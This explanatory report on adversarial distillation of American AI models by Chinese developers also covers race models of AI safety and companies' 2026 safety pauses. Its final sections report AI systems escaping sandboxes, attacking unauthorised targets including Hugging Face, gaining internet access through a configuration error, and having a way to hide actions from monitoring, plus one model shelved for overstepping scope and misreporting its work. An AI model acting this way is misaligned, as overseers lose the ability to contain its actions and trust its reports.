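P is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of 10 percent, the token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at 90 percent. The student always predicts from the teacher's earlier tokens, so it is trained on each step of the teacher's answer as well as the conclusion.

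Google researchers developed a richer method in 2015, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals can't do this with a hosted model because the developer doesn't reveal those probabilities, so they have to learn from the written answers alone.

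Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The dispute is about adversarial distillation, a term the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses in *Adversarial Distillation*. This often involves covert access and a breach of the original developer's terms.

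A rival's model can also help with other parts of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes followers using American models to clean their training data and grade their own model's answers. A grader needs little ability to confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but a great deal to judge whether someone has translated a whole program into another programming language without breaking any features.

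### Why answers carry expensive skills

Leading developers can't distil a better model, because none exists. They increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for o1 and DeepSeek for R1. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

Reinforcement learning wastes most of its computation when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model is trained as R1 was, on groups of 16 answers, but solves a certain kind of problem only once in 1,000 attempts. Each group then has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a right answer, so the model learns nothing from more than 98 percent of the groups.

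If the model first studies a teacher's worked solutions and improves to one success in ten, the chance of at least one right answer in a group rises to 81 percent. The follower has skipped the stage where practice is least productive, which the teacher's developer had to pay for. The real saving is smaller than this example suggests, because a developer without a teacher can start with easier problems.

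A worked solution also carries more information than a reward. The student can learn from every token of the solution, while the reward depends only on whether the whole answer was right.

### From copied style to copied skill

Distilling a rival's chatbot worked badly at first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models improved little or not at all unless the training data covered the task well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without most of its ability. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better underlying models than from imitation.

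DeepSeek later got much better results when it trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to a study cited by the Hindustan Times. A more persuasive style couldn't have produced that gain, because the test's answers are either right or wrong.

Since 2023, teacher models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning, so a student model could imitate the method as well as the answer. Developers could now check mathematics and code automatically and discard the mistakes. The student models also started out more capable, an improvement Gudibande and colleagues had recommended.

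Followers were also collecting far more data. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that two Chinese companies had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models by February 2026. Even the lower figure is a thousand times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

DeepSeek's experiment doesn't show what a rival can achieve, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could read all of its reasoning. A rival that sees only a summary of the reasoning would probably gain less.

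### What the American companies have reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

CNAS compares the haul with the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It claims that even a third of the haul would be "orders of magnitude" larger. By Lambert's estimate, a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged the same number of tokens as the rest, its own share would be 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

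In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges since April (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much higher figures. The last column below is calculated from Anthropic's counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
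|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million. DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in those two weeks as Anthropic had reported for it in February. Lambert had called DeepSeek's earlier use negligible, but its use is no longer negligible.

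Not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Xiaomi used some to grade answers. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work and saved at least some of those replies for training. If so, they exposed their customers' private data to an American company.

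These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company gains commercially if governments restrict its rivals. Outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. CNAS notes that OpenAI has also reported distillation by named Chinese companies, and that Google has described similar activity without naming anyone.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model and acquiring banned Nvidia chips, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* adds that the chips were allegedly in Thailand. If both accusations are true, we can't tell from K3's performance how much Moonshot gained from distillation and how much from the chips.

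Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). The Chinese government accused American companies of copying Chinese models and denounced American "hegemony" in AI.

AI Under Heaven reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, called distillation a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. Both are right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the charge that companies used stolen credentials and false identities.

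*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written for Interconnected by someone who had visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects that people blame a whole country for what three companies did. By September, Anthropic had accused seven companies, but not ByteDance.

### The response in Washington

On 23 April 2026, the White House's science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The office promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish them, as CNAS reports.

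The government has found it harder to act. Its export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). In August, officials were considering a ban on Chinese models (Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*). A ban could reduce Chinese companies' income, but it wouldn't stop them from distilling. It would also hurt American start-ups that build on Chinese models.

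By mid-September, the Trump administration had not imposed sanctions on the distillers or added them to its trade blacklist, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. It was cautious partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones. Lawmakers were considering penalties of their own.

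Helping companies share information carries less diplomatic risk. A distiller can spread its requests over several providers, so each sees only part of the campaign. Legal and privacy rules limit what the providers can tell each other, and Anthropic may see little of what customers do with Claude through Amazon's cloud. Toner recommended that Congress support the sharing of threat intelligence, partly because it would also help against other kinds of misuse.

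### How much of the gap distillation closes

ChinaTalk describes the most detailed estimate, made by the Institute for Progress. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, the institute estimated that the 16-fold American advantage in computing should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It then used the limited experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's work with small models, to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

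If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the first part of the estimate works like this:

lead = months per doubling × log₂(16) = 3.25 × 4 = 13 months

Recovering 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing power would. This large benefit is still consistent with the argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* that learning from a leader's releases probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a follower that understood a new model immediately might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

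The result depends heavily on how much lead each doubling of computing power gives. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years, so a 16-fold advantage would give 14 to 29 months. Chinese models trail by about six and a half months, so distillation and everything else that helps followers would have to account for the difference of 8 to 22 months.

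The institute's figures match the observed lag almost exactly, since 13 minus 6.5 is 6.5. But they match only if being behind brings no other savings. ChinaTalk calls these other savings *drafting*, after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. A follower can also read published methods, adopt choices the leader has already tested, and buy training data months later at a lower price, so ChinaTalk puts the total benefit above 6.5 months.

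ChinaTalk also thinks the true lag is about nine months, because American companies keep their best models unreleased for longer. If China would be 13 months behind without any drafting, a nine-month lag means drafting saves it only four months. Drafting can save more than 6.5 months only if the American advantage in computing is worth more than 15 months.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. His estimate agrees with the institute's result but probably isn't independent of it. Khan has written on AI policy for the institute, and ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* describes his centre as affiliated with it.

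Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' later training, or that anyone can easily express its effect in months. Training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A follower has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power.

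These objections weaken the link between DeepSeek's experiment and the 6.5 months. A small model tripling its score on one test is weak evidence of how much time a company saves on a very large model that also needs months of its own training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that copied answers give a model a good start in reasoning but don't account for most Chinese progress. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly.

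However, Lambert was writing in February, before the much larger campaigns. Anthropic's later report says that developers also used Claude for reinforcement learning itself, with Alibaba using it to help develop practice environments and Z.ai using it to write tasks and judge answers. The follower still has to generate its own attempts, but it can do less of the surrounding work itself.

CNAS argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for such capable companies to spend so much on distillation if it weren't helping them. The spending is good evidence that they find distillation useful, but it doesn't show how much time they save, because a company in a fierce price war might pay as readily to save one month as six.

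A proper test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the underlying model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models do best in coding and science, perhaps because those skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers concentrated on the most useful skills. For now, copying seems likely to give a benefit of a few months, and 6.5 months is a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error.

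### Whether a distiller can overtake

Zhang Yiming banned the distillation of other companies' models at ByteDance in July 2026. He argued that distillation would help the company catch up but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader, according to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase in AI Under Heaven. ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, after distilling OpenAI's products. According to another report, the motive for the new ban was to avoid angering the White House.

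The training objective partly supports Zhang. The loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does, so perfect imitation produces a model that is only as good as the teacher. But a follower doesn't have to imitate everything. Suppose a teacher solves 60 percent of a set of problems on the first attempt and 80 percent within ten attempts. If the follower keeps only the correct solutions, its student may learn to solve more than 60 percent on the first attempt. The student can then improve further through its own practice.

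A distilled model can overtake the model it learned from. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because the company had distilled Opus so well. But Anthropic had full access to both models and plenty of computing power, and Chinese distillers have neither.

Kimi K3 came closer to showing that a distiller can lead, though only in one popular skill. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that within hours of launching, K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. But scaling01 calculated that it was still about five months behind on Epoch's general index.

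Timing is a more serious obstacle. A follower can't distil a rival's model until it gets access to it, and then it has to collect the model's answers and train on them. If it relies on distillation for each advance, it will always arrive later than the leader. To overtake, it must use the computing and time it saves to discover something of its own.

Zhang's warning is most convincing about what companies neglect. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". According to the Hindustan Times, Zhang accepted that ByteDance was falling behind because of its ban. Unlike some smaller rivals, ByteDance has other sources of income, so it can afford to fall behind.

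### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Some distillers had found ways to recover it, and in the autumn both companies moved to fix a weakness that researchers had discovered in August. They also use classifiers, programs that look for signs of distillation in customers' requests. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban those accounts together. It can demand proof of identity, and it has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses, so distillers pay for failed attempts too.

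Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI reports that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. No outsider has confirmed either figure. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so part of the apparent fall could be due to distillers hiding their traffic better.

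Even a real cut of 90 percent might leave followers with a lot of data. It would reduce the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report to 19 million, which is still more than the total that caused alarm in February. A cut of 99 percent would leave 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Large models probably need more examples than DeepSeek's small one, and not every exchange is useful. But if followers give up their least valuable requests first, a 90 percent cut will remove less than 90 percent of the benefit.

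Hiding a model's reasoning works best when the answer is short, as in a mathematics problem. In programming, the customer still receives the finished code and can see many of the model's actions, because they take place on the customer's computer. A follower can run the code and train on the examples that work. Coding was a main target of the largest campaigns and is the skill in which followers have come closest to the frontier. The new defences may therefore be least effective in coding, where distillation has helped most.

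Distillers can also turn to a less protected model. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it considered less well protected. Once one Chinese developer has copied a skill into its own model and released the weights, the others can learn from that model without using an American one.

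Better defences still improve safety, because the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a company can't prevent this just by blocking questions about weapons and hacking.

Anthropic's measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, the Hindustan Times reports. At the annual rate of $65 billion it had reached by August, that would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year. It isn't clear how much of the lost revenue would have come from distillers and how much from ordinary customers. Toner warned that strict defences would probably block some legitimate use as well.

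A company could protect itself much better by refusing to sell direct access to its best models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But Lambert doesn't expect any leading developer to stop selling direct access altogether, because so much of its business depends on those sales. He thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible, and that limiting chip sales would slow Chinese developers far more.

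### Whether the lag will grow to nine months

By late 2026, some observers expected Chinese models to fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine, but names no forecaster and gives no method. It attributes the expected increase to the new defences and tighter limits on chips.

There are signs of each effect. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American developers hide their models' reasoning.

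The Institute for Progress's figures show why the two causes are hard to separate. Suppose the lag rises from 6.5 to 9 months. That could happen if distillation became about 40 percent less useful. It could also happen if distillation stayed as useful as before but followers' computing power fell by about 40 percent, since each halving adds 3.25 months to the lag. Faster growth in American computing power would have the same effect.

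Better defences would also take time to lengthen the lag. Chinese developers still have the answers they collected before the autumn, and a model released in November may have been trained on them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month only 64 days behind on Raschka's measure, so the new defences had not yet produced an obvious delay. Old answers will become less useful as American models improve, so 2027 will be a better test of the defences.

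Tom's Hardware also points to a wide gap on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47. Some of that gap comes from recent changes to the index's tests, so it can't show how far the new defences set Chinese developers back.

Comparing ByteDance with Moonshot and DeepSeek could help separate the effects of distillation defences from those of chip limits. If ByteDance follows its own ban, better defences against distillation shouldn't slow it down, but a shortage of chips would. If Moonshot and DeepSeek fell further behind in 2027 and ByteDance did not, the loss of distillation would be the likelier cause. If all three fell behind together, the chip limits would be a better explanation. The comparison is only partial because ByteDance is richer than the other two and may find it easier to replace the chips it loses.

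## Whether rivalry makes developers less careful

When copying keeps followers close behind, the leader may decide that it can't be careful without losing its lead. Casper and his co-authors argue against racing partly because of this worry, and Amodei wants an agreed pace partly for the same reason. Economic models show how a shorter lead could reduce safety, though in some conditions a closer race is safer. Some companies have loosened their safety rules because of competitors, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 with rivals close behind.

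### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

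After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40 percent chance of working and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

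Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by some gap. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety until it is lower than the leader's by more than the gap. It can therefore choose between two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, it gets slightly less than the leader's safety minus the gap.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety.

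The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It reaches that limit when the two payoffs are equal:

safety − gap = (1 − enmity) × safety

Rearranging gives:

safety = gap / enmity

If the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without these intermediate steps. The table shows the formula's results for an enmity of 0.5.

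| Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Follower's payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | just under 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | just under 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | just under 0.1 | 0.1 |

If copying halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety also halves, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. The leader is as capable and as cautious by nature as before, but it takes more risk because the follower can now overtake it more easily.

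These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured enmity or safety on such a scale. The gap in the model is also a difference in capability rather than time, so the model omits the time for safety work that a leader loses when everyone moves faster.

Lowering enmity helps as much as widening the gap. With a gap of 0.2, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise should make a company less desperate to win, if rivals believe it.

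### What the teams know and how many there are

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is low, capabilities are close together, and cutting corners can easily decide the race. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Maximum 0.5, enmity 0.5 | Maximum 2, enmity 1 |
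|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team then can't tell whether being less careful would help it win. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close, even if both are strong.

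Bostrom had this kind of result in mind when he warned that openness about capabilities could make a race worse. AI developers know a great deal about their rivals' capabilities, because benchmarks and product launches show how close those rivals are.

Adding teams usually increases the risk of disaster. When every team's capability is public and the settings are those in the first column, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Copying can therefore increase the risk in this model both by closing gaps and by adding competitors. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

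### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They study two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, and the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in score:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead))

*Decisiveness* measures how reliably the better score wins. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 50 percent of the time if decisiveness is 0, 73 percent if it is 5, and almost always if it is 50. As decisiveness grows very large, luck no longer affects the outcome, and the leader's safety is again the gap divided by enmity.

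Luck generally makes the race safer, because when luck matters more (low decisiveness), cutting corners adds danger but only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. Luck also affects whether public information makes the race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and riskier after that.

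Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Large language models seem closer to the second case, because developers have known since GPT-3 that more computing tends to bring better results. But an AI company that loses the lead can try again with its next model, so the companies aren't competing for a single final prize.

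The 2013 model also leaves out the losers' precautions. This is unrealistic for AI because every developer trains and tests its own models, and any of them could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let both states' precautions affect the chance of disaster. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.5, and both states' precautions count equally, each takes three-quarters as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each state gains less from being careful, because its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

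For example, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing major results on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Once success looked likely, the United States became secretive and went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

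A government can race against a rival that is far behind if it believes the rival is ahead. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States responded by rapidly building its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it isn't a test of the model.

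### When a closer race can be safer

In the 2013 model, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. This result depends on the assumption that the follower has nothing to gain from using a dangerous technology after it has lost. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, drops this assumption and examines when a state would use a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower waits until it has caught up.

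Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as finding that a wider gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A follower that dreads its rival's victory may prefer to gamble on an unsafe technology, and the further behind it is, the less it has to lose. Supporters of a long American lead should take this possibility seriously, because they also tend to describe the contest with China as one neither side could bear to lose.

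If copying is very easy, it could also weaken the race by making first place less valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies have less reason to skimp on safety if late entrants can do as well as pioneers. Anthropic's success after entering the chatbot market late fits this argument. But AI companies still behave as if being ahead is worth a great deal.

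The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the extreme case, where every company publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead by working faster. Each company's research also advances everyone's AI, so the company has to take into account all the danger it adds. In the model, companies then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

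This supports the view that capabilities should spread, but only if they spread almost instantly and completely. Gan notes that real open releases are delayed and that companies keep some research private. A follower three to seven months behind is close enough to worry a leader, who can still gain from staying ahead. Partial copying may therefore keep the incentive to race while removing the spare time that a larger lead would give.

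### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan also tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months. They would take 69 months if a rule held all three to a single pace chosen for their joint benefit.

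The slower pace reduces the risk because it gives safety research more time before the most dangerous models arrive. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent in the race to 4.1 percent under the common rule. Forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6 percent.

Competing companies go too fast because they want the commercial prize for arriving first and because each ignores the part of the danger that falls on its competitors. Gan estimates that the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, that share falls to 44 percent.

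These results rest on assumptions, not on measurements of competition in the real industry. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half of their computing power on research. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes them spend that much. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates or risks.

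In this model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but not to any limit on speed. The audits could make development safer, but each company would still gain as much from going faster.

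### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants to test how people behave in a simplified race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

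Players who often chose the unsafe option were more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when this maximum was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Their other prediction also failed, because people's general attitude to risk didn't predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

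A later analysis of the data suggested that players were responding to their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen it. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were further ahead tended to be more careful, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

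The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every player had a competitor. A comparison group playing alone would have made it a better test. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worst AI accidents would harm others too. Even so, the result fits the idea of a race to the bottom, in which one developer's shortcut encourages others to take shortcuts too.

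### Why companies still have reasons to be careful

Companies in many industries compete to launch products quickly without abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues, all affiliated with OpenAI at the time, think the most plausible explanation is that companies in older industries face consequences for their failures. A drug company that skips its tests can lose customers, face lawsuits or be penalized by regulators. These pressures set a minimum level of safety, which companies stay above while they compete.

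They argue that the same pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and often neither can the developer. An accident may harm people who never used the product. If the damage is great enough, the company won't be able to pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Regulators may also struggle to keep up with a technology that changes so quickly.

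Companies' fear of slowing down alone is an example of what economists call a *collective action problem*. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- Companies trust each other to keep their promises.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that breaks ranks doesn't gain much.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

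A company with a rival close behind loses more by slowing down alone, which discourages cooperation. But if that rival can copy any advance within months, the company also gains less by abandoning cooperation. Outside inspectors could improve trust whatever the size of the lead, because companies would no longer have to take each other's word.

Companies could cooperate on safety, for example by agreeing on a minimum amount of testing, and still compete on price and quality. Competition is often good for the public, as in the price war that DeepSeek started. It becomes harmful when companies compete by cutting precautions that protect people other than their customers.

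### Evidence that competition has loosened safeguards

Google is an early example. It had developed its own chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but had been cautious about releasing them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says Google invented the key technologies but was surprised by ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its internal reviews. Google said it was still testing its technology to make sure it was safe. It announced its rival chatbot, Bard, a few weeks later.

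In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months. People who knew about the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but some problems take a long time to find.

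The same month, OpenAI changed its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The change doesn't mean that OpenAI has relaxed its requirements, but it openly ties OpenAI's level of caution to that of its least careful rival, much as the race models predict.

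OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence that rivalry makes developers less careful. After Google released a strong new model, chief executive Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. This shows that OpenAI responded quickly to a competitor, but a company can move staff from advertising to its main product without cutting any safety tests. Second Thoughts also mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 "without much polish", but a lack of polish is little evidence of less care over safety.

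Anthropic is the clearest case of a company giving up a commitment because of its rivals. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for its next models. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause on its own, and said it might not pause if it lacked a significant lead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but the change also shows that a close competitor can affect what a safety-minded company will promise.

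### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, companies showed more restraint than these policies required. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, shows that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

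After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also created a test to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked unauthorised targets in 48 percent of cases when running without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so the result needs outside confirmation.

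A second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the changes it made, including moving the models into offline environments. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training.

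The pause therefore led to repairs, but it didn't settle whether OpenAI's systems were secure. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the repairs.

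In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on the company's new test of the same kind of behaviour, so a good result for one model evidently didn't guarantee one for the next.

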